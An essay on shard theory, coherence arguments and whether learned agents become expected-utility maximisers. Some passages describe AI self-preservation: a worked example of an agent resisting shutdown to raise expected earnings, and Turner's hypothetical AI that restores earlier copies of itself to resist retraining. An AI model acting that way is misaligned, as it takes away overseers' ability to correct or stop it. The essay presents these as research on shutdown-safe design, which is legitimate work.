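There is some biological evidence for bidding in simple behaviour. In the lamprey, a jawless fish, separate brain regions each handle one behaviour, such as tracking prey, fleeing or clinging to a rock. Each region sends a signal to a structure called the striatum, and the signal is stronger when the behaviour suits the situation. The striatum lets the strongest signal through. This is very similar to what Pope and Turner describe, but a lamprey doesn't have to plan much.

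Another commenter in the same discussion gave a fuller version of Ngo's complaint that shard theorists neglect how agents emerge from shards. This commenter considers shard theory an improvement on treating an AI either as a bag of heuristics or as a rational agent, but objects that it explains little about how shards develop. The theory starts with very simple shards, such as a rule for going to a diamond when one is nearby, and ends with shards that have their own beliefs and desires and negotiate with one another. Researchers already expected AI to begin as a crude bag of heuristics and end as a rational agent, without knowing what would happen in between. The commenter argues that shard theory reproduces this mystery on a smaller scale, inside the agent.

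The gap weakens Pope's answer to Filan's question about the kind of thought that goes into building a laptop. If shards stay simple, the planner must do most of that thinking, and shard theory has no detailed account of the planner. If shards become planners, each might be a small-scale expected utility maximiser. Pope and Turner deny that shards are full agents, but the theory leaves much open. When Filan asked whether the same shard could both propose plans and judge them, Pope declined to answer because he knew of no evidence that would settle it.

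The equation for learning from thoughts can fill in part of the middle. Reward first strengthens the last step before the juice. The child then learns a high estimate for the position just before that step, so any step that leads to this position also gives a positive δ. Repeating this process produces long chains of useful steps from many starting points. A child who has learned such chains will look far-sighted in her own home. But chains of reinforced habits don't explain how people can put steps together in an order that nobody has tried, to reach a goal that nobody has reached, as the designers of the first laptop must have done.

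Turner accepts that there is a gap. He said he had some unpublished models and was working on pseudocode for how an agent made of shards might plan reflectively. He later explained that he got stuck and burned out before getting past the introductory material. Theory also seemed less important to him while he hadn't confirmed that real networks develop several situational shards, so he turned to experiments on a maze-solving network.

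He does dispute Ngo's claim that machine-learning researchers already held this view. He thinks they expected a collection of shallow statistical rules, whereas he expects heuristics that build on one another until they amount to intelligence. This is a real difference, but it will remain hard to test until someone describes how the heuristics build on one another.

Ngo proposes a process he calls value systematization, in which an agent comes to see its narrow values as instances of a simpler and broader one. A child may start with separate inclinations to comfort her brother, share with her friends and be gentle with the cat. Later she may see all of these as ways of caring about the welfare of others. Some people become utilitarians, who think that one should always do whatever produces the most wellbeing overall. Ngo sees this as ordinary moral shards combining into something much more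 goal-directed. He would like shard theorists to study the whole range from heuristics to agents, an idea he traces to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

Value systematization resembles Pope's learned preference for symmetry, and Filan's veganism could be an example of either. In Pope's account, a principle competes with older influences such as appetite and habit, whereas in Ngo's, the broad value can override older, narrower values, which then survive only where it supports them. Vegans disagree about oysters, which have no brain and may feel nothing. Someone who avoids animal products only because animals suffer, and who is confident that oysters don't, should be willing to eat them. Someone with a separate shard against eating animals may still recoil. Vegans of both kinds exist, so the broad value seems to override the others in some people but not in everyone.

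Systematization brings an agent closer to expected utility maximisation, because a few broad values that apply everywhere are easier to express as a single function than many narrow ones. But not all values fall under a common broader value. A taste for juice and loyalty to a sister, for example, seem to share only something as vague as wanting things to go well.

### How could anyone identify a shard?

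Letting thoughts count as context makes shard theory apply to much more of human life, but also harder to refute. The theory has no procedure for finding shards, and Chan says he wouldn't know how to identify one in a neural network or even in himself. If a man holds back a rude remark, one can suppose that a shard noticed the rude thought, and if he makes the remark, that the shard was inactive or that another shard outbid it.

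Pope and Turner tried to show that shard theory rules out some behaviour. In the post that introduced the baby and the juice, they consider a made-up claim that people become more timid when surrounded by tall sunflowers, and so are easier to sell things to. To explain this, a shard theorist would have to point to past occasions when reward strengthened timid thoughts near sunflowers. There don't seem to be any, and if anything people have pleasant associations with sunflowers. They conclude that no such shard exists.

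This is a weak test, since nobody had reported that sunflowers make people timid. If a psychologist discovered that they do, it would be easy to invent a history that explained it. For example, children learn to defer to people who tower over them, and very tall plants might bring back the feeling of being small. The rats that ran to the salt sprayer are a more serious test, since their behaviour was real and Pope had to add an innate routine to explain it.

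When a reader asked for falsifiable predictions, Turner said the best way to refute shard theory was to disprove its assumptions. The theory would fail if the brain didn't use reinforcement learning, and it would probably leave most of human motivation unexplained if evolution had built that motivation out of specialised modules. He thinks the theory's consequences are harder to test, because each person's shards depend on their own history of rewards. People also have a wide range of values, so a correct theory shouldn't rule many out. These points are reasonable, but shards could be the wrong units even if all the assumptions are true, since a brain that learns from reward might learn a single consistent set of preferences.

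Expected utility theorists have a similar problem because they can add to their list of outcomes, as with the hidden Oreos, much as shard theorists can add to their list of contexts. Either theory becomes testable if its supporters settle the list before they look at the behaviour.

This is difficult with people, because their thoughts are hard to observe and nobody has recorded their past rewards. With a neural network, researchers can record all of training and can read and change the internal states. Dathathri and colleagues could recover the original GPT-2 exactly by setting the strength of their classifier to zero. A similar test would be a reasonable standard for a shard. A researcher would specify which internal states activate the shard, predict how the network will behave in those contexts with and without it, and check that removing it changes little elsewhere. Chan suggested starting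 with small agents trained by reinforcement learning.

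## Must a capable agent be an expected utility maximiser?

Many people in AI safety have thought they could choose between the two accounts without examining any particular brain or network. They argue that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes give up things it wants for nothing, and that a highly capable agent wouldn't do that. Filan relied on this argument when he asked on AXRP about never losing a gold coin. He suggested that if shards learn not to waste resources, the theorems about expected utility may apply to the whole person.

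There is an objection to deal with before the argument itself. If even a brick maximises some utility function, the conclusion may be empty.

### A utility function for anything

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this objection in a 2018 post, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Take any agent at all, and let π be its policy, the rule that gives its action in every situation. Then define a utility function over complete histories of the universe:

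U(h) = 1 if the agent follows π at every point in history h, and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows π gets an expected utility of 1, the maximum possible. Shah's example is a robot that only ever twitches. It perfectly maximises the function that gives 1 to histories in which it twitches at every moment. Nobody can money-pump the robot either, because it has no preferences about money or anything else that a trader could take from it.

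We can't write this function down without already knowing everything the robot would do, so it doesn't help us predict the robot's behaviour. Shah concludes that avoiding exploitation doesn't by itself make an AI system pursue goals in the ordinary sense. Anyone who expects AI systems to pursue goals needs another reason, such as that people will build such systems because they find them useful.

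Pope's version of the objection is about neural networks and their energy functions. He didn't name the research he had in mind, but *Transformers from an Optimization Perspective* (Yang, Huang and Wipf, 2022) gives a result of this sort for the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models.

A transformer represents each word of a text by a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts. Attention replaces each vector with a weighted average of all the vectors, giving more weight to similar ones. A feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. For attention in its simplest form, Yang and colleagues use this energy, where yᵢ is the vector for word i:

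E = −Σᵢ Σⱼ exp(−½‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²) + ½ Σᵢ ‖yᵢ‖²

The energy is low when the vectors are close to one another and close to zero. If a text has two words and each vector is a single number, 1 for the first word and 0 for the second, the energy is −2.71. In one step of attention, each word's new value is a weighted average of the two values, with a weight of 1 on its own and exp(−½), or about 0.61, on the other. The new values are 0.62 and 0.38, and the energy falls to −3.68. Yang and colleagues prove that a step like this never raises the energy.

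The feed-forward step has its own energy. Lowering one energy and then the other doesn't always lower their sum, but the paper shows that it does under certain conditions, as long as the vectors are not already near the minimum. The proof requires symmetric weights, so that any two words score each other equally before the averaging. Ordinary transformers don't have this restriction, and the paper leaves that problem largely unsolved. In a test of a 12-layer transformer with symmetric weights, the energy fell from layer to layer when averaged over 200 reviews from each of two standard sets of film reviews.

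This is weaker than the exact match Pope described, where the network's output is the minimum of the energy function. In the experiment, the energy of the vectors was still decreasing at the last layer. Later work also restricts the weights. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) restates the result for a symmetric transformer whose layers share their weights, and *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* derives a form of attention in which some weights are tied. Ren, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers as Intrinsic Optimizers*, propose a more general framework that covers several forms of attention.

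An exact version is trivial to construct. For any network that outputs f(x) on input x, the function ‖y − f(x)‖² has its minimum at y = f(x). But this function contains the whole network, just as Shah's function contains the robot's whole policy.

Pope's point holds even if the match is only approximate. The energy also fell in transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing and presumably had no preferences. So we can infer very little from the existence of such a function about whether a system has preferences, let alone what they are.

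### When the description has content

One reply is to count only simple utility functions. Shah's function for an arbitrary policy is as complicated as the policy, whereas "it wants to win at chess" is short and predicts much of what a chess program does. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *consequentialists one way pattern traps* doubts that simplicity is enough. The commenter thinks a transformer probably has a reasonably concise energy function, about as complex as its weights, that refers to weights and activations instead of beliefs and goals. We couldn't use that function to learn what any of the characters a language model can play wants.

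A strict enough standard of simplicity would exclude a function as complicated as the weights. But the commenter is right that a simple function need not describe a goal. For instance, light usually takes the quickest path between two points, so one can predict its path by minimising travel time, but nobody concludes from this that light has a goal.

A better reply, which Pope concedes, is to restrict what the utility function may depend on. But restricting it to bread and money, for example, rules out wasteful trades only if the agent also prefers more of each. Otherwise it could be indifferent between all amounts of bread and money, and any behaviour, including twitching, would maximise its utility.

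One can also restrict the outcomes too much. Some discussions of AI assume that utility depends only on how the world ends up, but few human values do. Someone who doesn't want people killed would not be satisfied by a plan that killed many and then restored the population to its old size.

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* suggests attributing a goal to an animal when doing so improves our predictions. We can predict the behaviour of a rat in an experiment better by treating it as seeking food than by treating it as following a routine, because it still reaches the food when the experimenter changes its surroundings. An infected ant's actions over a day work against one another, so assuming that it had one consistent aim all day would make our predictions worse. By this standard, the claim that an agent maximises expected utility is substantive and may be false. The coherence argument is supposed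 to show that the claim is true of any sufficiently capable agent.

### The coherence argument

The best-known version is in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research. He argues that if someone makes trade-offs between things they already want without needlessly giving up any of them, we can view that person as assigning consistent numbers to everything they want.

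One of his examples is a hospital that has to divide its budget between different ways of saving lives. Suppose it spends $2 million on a treatment that saves one life and refuses to spend $100,000 on another treatment that would also save one. If twenty patients need the cheaper treatment, moving the money would save nineteen more lives at no extra cost. To avoid such waste, the administrators must act as if a life has about the same price throughout the hospital, even if they have never written a price down or don't approve of the idea.

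Yudkowsky also discusses a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people would rather have $1 million for certain than a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. Many of the same people would rather have a 45 per cent chance of $5 million than a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. Holding both preferences violates independence, because the second choice is the same as the first but preceded by a coin toss in which tails means getting nothing.

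Suppose a woman with these preferences has the 50 per cent chance of $1 million. Before the toss, she pays a penny to exchange it for the 45 per cent chance of $5 million. If the coin lands heads, she has a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, and she pays another penny to go back to the certain million. If it lands tails, she gets nothing and has still paid the first penny. Either way, she would have been better off refusing both trades.

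Some decision theorists think her mistake was to reconsider after the toss. She could have chosen a plan for the whole game in advance and kept to it, paying one penny for a gamble that she preferred when she made the plan. Her preferences lead to a loss only if she doesn't do this.

### Paying for mornings and evenings

The simplest money pump for contextual values involves an agent that prefers A in the morning and B in the evening. Suppose it starts with B and pays 1 dollar to swap B for A every morning and 1 dollar to swap back every evening. After 10 days it has B again and is 20 dollars poorer.

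But the agent may not have lost anything it cares about. A commuter who pays a dollar for the bus to work and another for the bus home also ends every day where she started, but the fares got her to work in the morning and home in the evening, as she wanted. Similarly, if "A in the morning" and "B in the evening" count as outcomes in their own right, the agent has bought ten of each.

The trader who runs the pump has no authority to say that the time of day doesn't matter to the commuter. But if outcomes could be divided without limit, any choices could be explained, so there has to be some restriction. The philosopher John Broome proposed that two outcomes should count as different only if it would be reasonable to prefer one to the other. The commuter's outcomes do count as different under this rule, since she has good reasons to want to be in different places at different times. The rule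 also means that one needs a view about which preferences are reasonable before one can say whether an agent has made a mistake.

Asking the agent to choose in advance is a more direct way to find out what it wants. Suppose that on Monday evening a trader offers to lock B in place until noon on Tuesday. An agent that likes having A in the morning will refuse, just as the commuter would refuse to be locked in her house. But an agent with a shard for B that is active only in the evening, and that controls whatever the agent does then, may pay a dollar for the lock. On Tuesday morning, having learned nothing new, it may pay another dollar to have the lock removed.

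Redescribing the outcomes by time of day doesn't help here. The agent chooses between A on Tuesday morning and B on Tuesday morning both times, but ranks them differently depending on when it chooses. One could divide the outcomes further, so that "B on Tuesday morning, as chosen on Monday evening" is separate from "B on Tuesday morning, as chosen on Tuesday". But an outcome that includes the occasion of every choice is close to Shah's complete histories, and almost any behaviour would then fit expected utility maximisation.

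The dieter who hides the Oreos is like the agent with the lock, except that hiding them is free and the calmer shards usually determine what the dieter does. So agents whose preferences reverse from one context to another are vulnerable to the pump, but it doesn't follow that every agent that avoids it is an expected utility maximiser.

### Are there any coherence theorems?

*There are no coherence theorems*, a 2023 post by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT), argues that people in AI safety had spent about fifteen years relying on theorems that don't exist. These theorems were supposed to show that an agent must either be representable as maximising expected utility or be liable to choose a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if it is worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about, and better in none. Thornley checked the theorems people cited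 and found that none of them has this conclusion.

Dominated strategies do not appear in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, or in the later theorems by Savage and by Bolker and Jeffrey. "Dutch book" arguments do involve a guaranteed loss, but they concern an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Someone can have consistent beliefs about the weather without a settled preference between sun and rain. The complete class theorem comes closest, because it connects avoiding dominated policies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

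Thornley traces the claim to a 2007 paper in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro overlooked completeness. In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives money-pump arguments for all four axioms. But his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so they depend on his argument for that axiom. Gustafsson also wants to show that the axioms are requirements of rationality, whereas people in AI safety want to predict what advanced systems will do.

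Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that "coherence theorem" was only a loose name for the theorem together with the money-pump arguments. This reply would answer the complaint in Thornley's title but not his objection about completeness.

Thornley argues that an agent's preferences can be incomplete even if it always chooses something when it must, because there are two ways to lack a preference between two options. One is indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take the first if a dollar is added to it. The other is what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and may still have none when the egg comes with a dollar.

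Let A be the egg, A+ the egg with a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A+ to A and has no preference between B and either of them. No utility function can represent these preferences. If having no preference meant equal utility, A+ and A would both have the same utility as B, and so as each other.

An agent with such a gap can lose money. Suppose it starts with A+ and a trader offers B in exchange. It has no preference between the two, so it may accept. The trader then offers A for B, and it may accept again. If it makes both trades, it ends up with the egg without the dollar. This can happen even if it knew in advance which trades were coming.

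Each time, though, the agent could have refused without acting against any preference. Thornley therefore suggests that an agent should never choose an option it considers worse than one it previously turned down. By trading A+ for B, the agent turned down A+. It considers A worse than A+, so under this rule it should keep the album.

The rule won't force an agent to act against its preferences if the agent can foresee its later options. Suppose the agent has turned down A+ and must now choose between C and D. It considers C worse than A+, so the rule makes it take D. This would go against its preferences only if it preferred C to D. But then D would also be worse than A+, because D would be worse than C, which is worse than A+. Both options would be worse than A+, and an agent that could foresee this would have kept A+.

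This proof requires the agent to have transitive strict preferences, know which trades are coming, and predict its own later choices. Real agents often don't know what they will be offered. But an agent with a utility function can also regret a trade when an unexpected offer arrives, and it does so because of ignorance rather than incomplete preferences.

A drawback of the rule is that it makes the agent's choices depend on its past. An agent that traded A+ for the album will refuse the plain egg, while an agent with the same preferences that was simply given the album may accept it. Gustafsson and others consider it irrational for preferences to depend on what is no longer available. They may be right about rationality, but all that matters for predicting AI systems is whether an agent can follow the rule, and remembering what it has turned down doesn't seem very difficult.

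### Committees and contracts

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, questioned completeness in his 2019 post *Why Subagents?* He pointed out that financial markets are very hard to exploit, although a market as a whole generally has no utility function. The trades a market will make depend on how wealth is currently distributed among its traders.

A committee whose members each have a veto is a simpler example. Suppose that two members assign these utilities to the options above:

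| | A+ | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second member | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Both members prefer A+ to A, but they disagree about how B compares with either. The first member vetoes trading A+ for B, and the second vetoes trading B for A or A+. No series of trades can take the committee from A+ to A, because every trade has to satisfy both members. So the committee has incomplete preferences but is safe from money pumps, and what it ends up with depends on what it started with. Wentworth thinks many real systems are better described as groups of subagents like this than as agents with one utility function.

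Four years later, Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell argued against this view in *Why Not Subagents?* A committee with vetoes is safe from losses, but it also passes up gains. For illustration, suppose it will receive one of two offers with equal probability. Under the first, the first member would gain 3 units of utility and the second would lose 1. The other offer would do the reverse. The committee will refuse whichever offer comes, so neither member gains anything. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each expects to gain 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.

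Both members should therefore sign the agreement. From then on, the committee accepts any offer that raises the sum of the members' utilities, so it acts like a single agent whose utility function is that sum. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences tend to be unstable, because an agent with them can usually do better by its own standards if it completes them.

This is a better argument than the money pump because it appeals to gains the agent is missing rather than a loss it can easily avoid. But the members need some idea of which offers are coming. If the first kind of offer were certain, the second member would lose by signing. Pope doubts bargaining between shards for the same reason. To give every shard the right weight, a person would have to predict all the contexts they would be in, and he thinks the computation required probably grows exponentially.

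Wentworth and Lorell also assume that each gap in an agent's preferences lies between two parties who have complete preferences and are ready to bargain. This fits a committee much better than it fits the person with the egg and the album. She may have no part that would give up almost anything for the egg. She may compare the two and find no answer, in which case no part of her would gain from a contract.

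The philosopher Adam Bales also examines the argument from exploitation in his 2023 paper on whether AI will avoid exploitation. He concludes that the argument fails, though he thinks the way it fails is useful for deciding how to model advanced AI. One gap in the argument is that an agent that could lose money to an ideal trader may never meet one, and protecting itself against every possible series of trades may cost more than the few dollars it would otherwise lose.

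The philosopher Sami Petersen defends incomplete preferences more formally in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). He states a rule for choosing between plans and proves that an agent with incomplete preferences can follow it without pursuing a dominated strategy. He also considers the worry that the rule might gradually make the agent behave as if its preferences were complete, which he calls trammelling.

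The example of the egg and the album shows why one might worry. After trading A+ for the album, Thornley's agent refuses the plain egg but is still willing to accept A+. An observer could explain both choices with a utility function in which the album equals A+ and exceeds A. Petersen argues that trammelling is limited, and that following the rule doesn't complete the agent's preferences in general. Here the observer's function works only for an agent with that history. An agent that had turned down the album for the plain egg could still choose either A or B, so the same function would mispredict its choices.

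Any single series of choices that avoids waste will usually fit some utility function, so it is misleading to ask whether the agent's actual choices fit one. One can tell complete preferences from incomplete ones only by comparing what the agent would do after different histories or with different offers.

### Building agents with gaps

Thornley has since proposed training AI agents to have incomplete preferences so that they won't resist shutdown. Preventing resistance is difficult if an agent's preferences are complete, because it is unlikely to be exactly indifferent between an early shutdown and a late one. Even if it were, a slight improvement in what it could achieve by running longer would give it a reason to resist, and a slight decline would give it a reason to seek shutdown.

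A preferential gap is less fragile. Thornley proposes that an agent should have preferences between possible futures in which it runs for the same length of time, but none between futures in which it runs for different lengths of time. On his definition, an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. In his example, someone may choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint.

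Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility but ignores how likely it is to run for different lengths of time. Suppose an agent trying to earn money for its user can either allow shutdown or spend 1 dollar resisting it. The table uses invented numbers.

| | Earned if shut down early | Earned if it runs to the end | Chance of early shutdown | Ordinary expected earnings |
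|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | $2 | $10 | 50% | $6.00 |
| Resist | $1 | $9 | 10% | $8.20 |

An agent that maximises ordinary expected earnings will resist shutdown, because resisting makes it more likely to run to the end. Thornley's agent only compares earnings between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. Resisting costs it a dollar whether it is shut down early or runs to the end, so it allows shutdown.

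Ordinary reinforcement learning is a poor way to train an agent like this. In the environments that researchers most often use, there is always an optimal policy that never chooses at random, and an agent that follows such a policy has complete preferences by Thornley's definition. He therefore gives the agent less reward when it keeps choosing futures of the same length, and prevents it from remembering which lengths it chose before. Since the agent can't deliberately alternate between lengths, its best policy is to choose at random. Thornley and his co-authors tried this on simple reinforcement learning agents in 2025 and found that it worked well.

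Such an agent might still decide to complete its preferences to protect itself from money pumps. Thornley answers that it can instead make a plan and keep to it, as in the rule about options already turned down. His experiments don't test this, because the simple agents in them don't reflect on their own preferences. But they show that agents can be deliberately trained to have incomplete preferences, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that learning to do well always leads to a single utility function.

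### What this means for contextual values

Incomplete preferences differ from contextual ones. The owner of the egg and the album has no preference between them in any context, whereas the agent with the lock has a clear preference in the evening and the opposite one in the morning. Thornley's rule protects the owner but does little for the agent with the lock, because his proof applies only to agents whose preferences stay the same while they trade.

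Whether an agent avoids these losses therefore depends largely on how its shards combine their bids, which shard theory leaves open. If whichever shard is active takes control, the agent will keep spending resources to undo its own decisions. If every shard can veto a plan, even when it would otherwise be dormant, the agent resembles Wentworth's committee, which avoids these losses but misses opportunities. A person who makes plans in a calm moment and keeps to them later can also avoid the losses, as people do when they make promises or hide biscuits from themselves. None of these arrangements requires a single function that scores every outcome.

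The coherence argument still constrains shard theory. An agent can't be very capable if its shards constantly undo one another's work, especially over long projects such as designing a laptop. Some of the shards active on Tuesday have to keep to plans that other shards produced on Monday. Expected utility theory requires much more than this, because an engineer can finish the laptop without having decided how much of her work she would give up for her sister, or for a glass of juice.

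## Would an agent made of shards turn itself into an expected utility maximiser?

An agent that can examine and rewrite its own way of deciding could do more than follow through on its earlier plans. If its shards keep interfering with one another, it can look for a way of deciding that prevents this and adopt it permanently. Shard theory's two founders disagree about what the result would be.

In 2024, Wei Dai asked Turner whether a shard-based agent would eventually become something like an expected utility maximiser, either because its shards had reached a compromise or because one had taken control. Turner answered with an example in which he cares about dogs and diamonds through two separate shards. The dog-shard sometimes makes him daydream about dogs while he is working, so he does worse in life overall and ends up with fewer diamonds and less time for dogs than he could have had.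 Both shards would gain from an arrangement without the daydreams, so he expects agents like this to settle into maximising expected utility.

Pope also once thought that an agent made of shards would turn itself into an expected utility maximiser. He expected the shards to make trades and sign insurance contracts. Such a contract would resemble the one that Wentworth and Lorell's committee members sign before they know which offer is coming. On AXRP, he allowed that the change might still be possible in principle, but said it would take too much computation.

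The trades and contracts are a metaphor. In Turner's account, the active shards bid for or against changing how the agent makes decisions, as they would for any other plan.

### Dogs and diamonds in numbers

Turner's example has no numbers, so the ones below are invented. The agent spends ten hours at a kennel and ten at a mine, and can use each hour to care for dogs or look for diamonds.

| | Dog care per hour | Diamonds per hour |
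|---|---|---|
| At the kennel | 4 | 1 |
| At the mine | 1 | 4 |

An agent whose shards are equally strong everywhere might split its time evenly between dog care and diamond hunting at both places. Five hours of dog care at the kennel and five at the mine give 20 + 5 = 25 units, and the same split gives it 25 diamonds. If it instead spends all its time at the kennel on dog care and all its time at the mine looking for diamonds, it gets 40 units of dog care and 40 diamonds, so neither shard has a reason to oppose the change.

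Suppose the agent maximises a weighted total, with a weight of w on dog care and 1 − w on diamonds. At the kennel it should care for dogs as long as 4w is at least 1 − w, which means w is at least 0.2. At the mine it should look for diamonds as long as 4(1 − w) is at least w, which means w is at most 0.8. The new policy is therefore optimal for any w from 0.2 to 0.8.

This agent maximises a fixed function, yet it would look like a dog lover at the kennel and a prospector at the mine, which is the kind of switching that shard theory describes. Different influences at different times can therefore add up to coherent behaviour. A commenter on LessWrong similarly complained that shard theorists move too quickly from "many contextual influences" to "not a utility maximiser".

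The example also shows how little we can infer about the function from the behaviour. Agents with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 act identically at the kennel and the mine. They would choose differently at a third place, where an hour yielded 3 units of dog care or 2 diamonds, because an agent there would choose dog care only if w were above 0.4. An agent could also get its 40 of each without any weights, if it had a dog-shard active only at kennels and a diamond-shard active only at mines.

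We could find out which kind of agent this is if someone discovered a rich seam under the kennel, so that an hour's digging there yielded 20 diamonds. An agent with any weight from 0.2 to 0.8 would start digging there, while the agent with only a dog-shard at the kennel would go on brushing dogs. The second agent could get more diamonds without providing less dog care. If it spent all ten of its hours at the mine and seven and a half of its hours at the kennel on dogs, it would still provide 40 units of dog care, and digging at the kennel for the remaining two and a half hours would yield 50 diamonds instead of 40. Turner predicts that an agent with enough insight into itself would notice this and change.

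A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 says what the compromise would have to look like. Suppose every member of a group ranks lotteries by expected utility, the group as a whole does so as well, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. Then, apart from an added constant, the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' functions:

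U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

If the group also prefers an option whenever one member prefers it and no other member objects, all the weights can be positive. With two shards, the result is the weighted total of dogs and diamonds.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply the weights on each member's utility. It also assumes the point in dispute, since it starts from a group that already maximises expected utility. And it requires each member to rank every lottery, including those in which it would be dormant. If most shards are like thermostats, they don't rank most lotteries. The theorem therefore gives the form of the settlement that fully developed agents would reach if they wanted a joint utility function, but it doesn't establish whether shards would reach one.

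### What the bargain would cost

Pope thinks the computation needed to find the weights probably grows exponentially. The weights depend on how often each context will come up and how much each shard has at stake in it, so the agent would somehow have to poll every shard about every context it expects to meet. If it predicts its future wrongly, it will also get the weights wrong.

The number of possible contexts grows exponentially with the number of features. Suppose a context has just 40 yes-or-no features, such as whether a dog is present or whether the agent is tired. There are 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. A program that checked a million per second would need nearly 13 days to check them all. With 60 features it would need more than 36,000 years, and any realistic situation has far more features.

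But the agent could estimate how often a given shard would be active from a sample of its likely future contexts, as pollsters do with voters. A sample of 10,000 would usually put the estimate within about one percentage point, whether there are a trillion contexts or a trillion trillion. The agent also doesn't need much precision. In the example above, an agent that guessed a weight of 0.3 when the fair one was 0.7 would have lost nothing at the kennel or the mine.

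Ordinary learning can also partly coordinate an agent's shards across contexts. If reward follows both dog care and diamonds, credit assignment will tend to strengthen dog care at the kennel and digging at the mine, without anything in the agent comparing the two places. However, this learning deals only with contexts that actually occur.

Two parts of Pope's argument still hold. First, sampling is likely to miss contexts that are rare but important. If a shard matters in one context out of a million, a sample of 10,000 has only about a 1 per cent chance of including such a context, and the shard that gets someone out of a burning building may well matter that rarely. Second, a larger sample can't correct a mistaken forecast of which contexts are coming. Someone who wrongly expects to spend her life among kennels will give her diamond-shard too little weight, however many contexts she samples.

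Turner more or less concedes the point about strange contexts. He writes that the agent that values dogs and diamonds wouldn't want to waste much computing power on a policy for situations it doesn't expect to meet, and that coherence matters most in the future it does expect. He describes the resulting utility function as a rule of thumb for making nearly Pareto-optimal decisions in relevant scenarios. A decision is Pareto-optimal if no shard could do better without another doing worse.

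Given that, the founders' views are closer than they sound. A complete settlement between shards looks hopeless because it would take too much thinking, but an agent could reach an approximate one by resolving each conflict when the loss from it exceeds the effort of thinking about it. Such an agent would waste little in familiar situations. It would still lack a single function that scores every outcome, because its settlements in different contexts might trade dogs for diamonds at different rates, and it would have no reason to reconcile them until the difference began to cause losses.

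Wei Dai would say that this is why the shards should agree on an explicit function. A list of deals covers only the situations someone has thought of, whereas a function that represents both shards' values also gives an answer in situations that neither foresaw. He added that such a function would make it easier for the agent to merge with similar agents later. This is a good reason to want one, but the agent still has to work out what the function is. A weighted sum is easy to write down when the outcomes are hours of dog care and numbers of diamonds. It is much harder when a shard responds to something like "being a good friend" and has never had to trade friendship off against a stranger's life.

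### How one shard could come to dominate

Wei Dai's other possibility was that one shard, or a coalition of them, overpowers the rest. One of shard theory's main claims, according to Chan's 2022 summary, is that shards which plan ahead will gain control. For instance, a shard for being healthy might steer someone away from a sweet shop. The shard for eating sweets then doesn't activate, so no reward strengthens it, while the health shard gets stronger each time its plan succeeds.

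Chan offers a toy model. Each shard i has a score zᵢ, and the agent follows its advice with probability

P(i) = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Suppose the sweet-shard has a score of 2, which never changes because the person never goes near sweets, while the health-shard starts at 0 and gains 1 every month. As the health-shard grows, the person goes from following the sweet-shard 88 per cent of the time to 50 per cent after two months, about 5 per cent after five, and about 1 time in 3,000 after ten.

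The model leaves out the most distinctive feature of shards, their dependence on context. It assumes that each shard's scores are the same in every situation. If the health-shard built up its strength at home by planning routes that avoided the shop, some of that strength may not carry over to a party where someone hands round a plate of fudge. The sweet-shard will be as strong there as on the day the diet began. It will disappear only if something weakens it, and Chan suggests regularisation, a family of training methods that discourage unnecessary complexity in a network. If training shrinks every weight by 0.1 per cent at each step, a shard that no reward reinforces will lose half its strength in about 700 steps. It is less clear whether brains do anything equivalent.

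Chan expects an agent to become more coherent over time if shard theory is right, but he has no firm view on how. He thinks it could happen through a seizure of power or through shards merging and reconciling.

Turner's most detailed story, *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, combines the two. He imagines how developers might train an AI that makes a lot of diamonds. He chose diamonds to avoid the complications of human values, and for this exercise he accepts that the AI kills everyone. He says he made up many of the details and that the story is not his best guess about how anyone will build advanced AI.

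The AI first gets broad training in predicting data and imitating people, so it already has a concept of diamonds. Its trainers then set it tasks, such as winning simulated chess games and solving mazes, that always end with a diamond and a reward. Because every task involves diamonds, training strengthens the diamond-shard in a huge range of situations. The trainers also offer the AI gambles, such as a choice between two diamonds for certain and a 50 per cent chance of five. They reward it for taking the gamble, which is worth 2.5 diamonds on average, so it learns to act more like a diamond maximiser.

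Eventually the AI learns to predict its own behaviour. Turner gives the example of someone who wants pretzels only when they are nearby. If she doesn't know this about herself, she will wrongly predict that she'll walk past the bag on her way out. An AI that keeps improving its predictions will likewise learn which situations activate which of its shards. It can then foresee that further training might make it care less about diamonds, and take precautions, such as automatically restoring an earlier copy of itself if its values drift.

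By this stage the AI also has shards for power, reward, games and human approval, and several diamond-shards. One of these activates when diamonds are nearby and makes the AI go and look at them. While doing this, it sometimes misses a brief opportunity to acquire 100 diamonds elsewhere, although it could have collected those first and looked at the nearby ones afterwards. All the shards concerned would do at least as well if the AI stopped making this mistake. This leads to an agreement between them that Turner calls a "values handshake", and the AI turns its shards into a single utility function that is active in every context.

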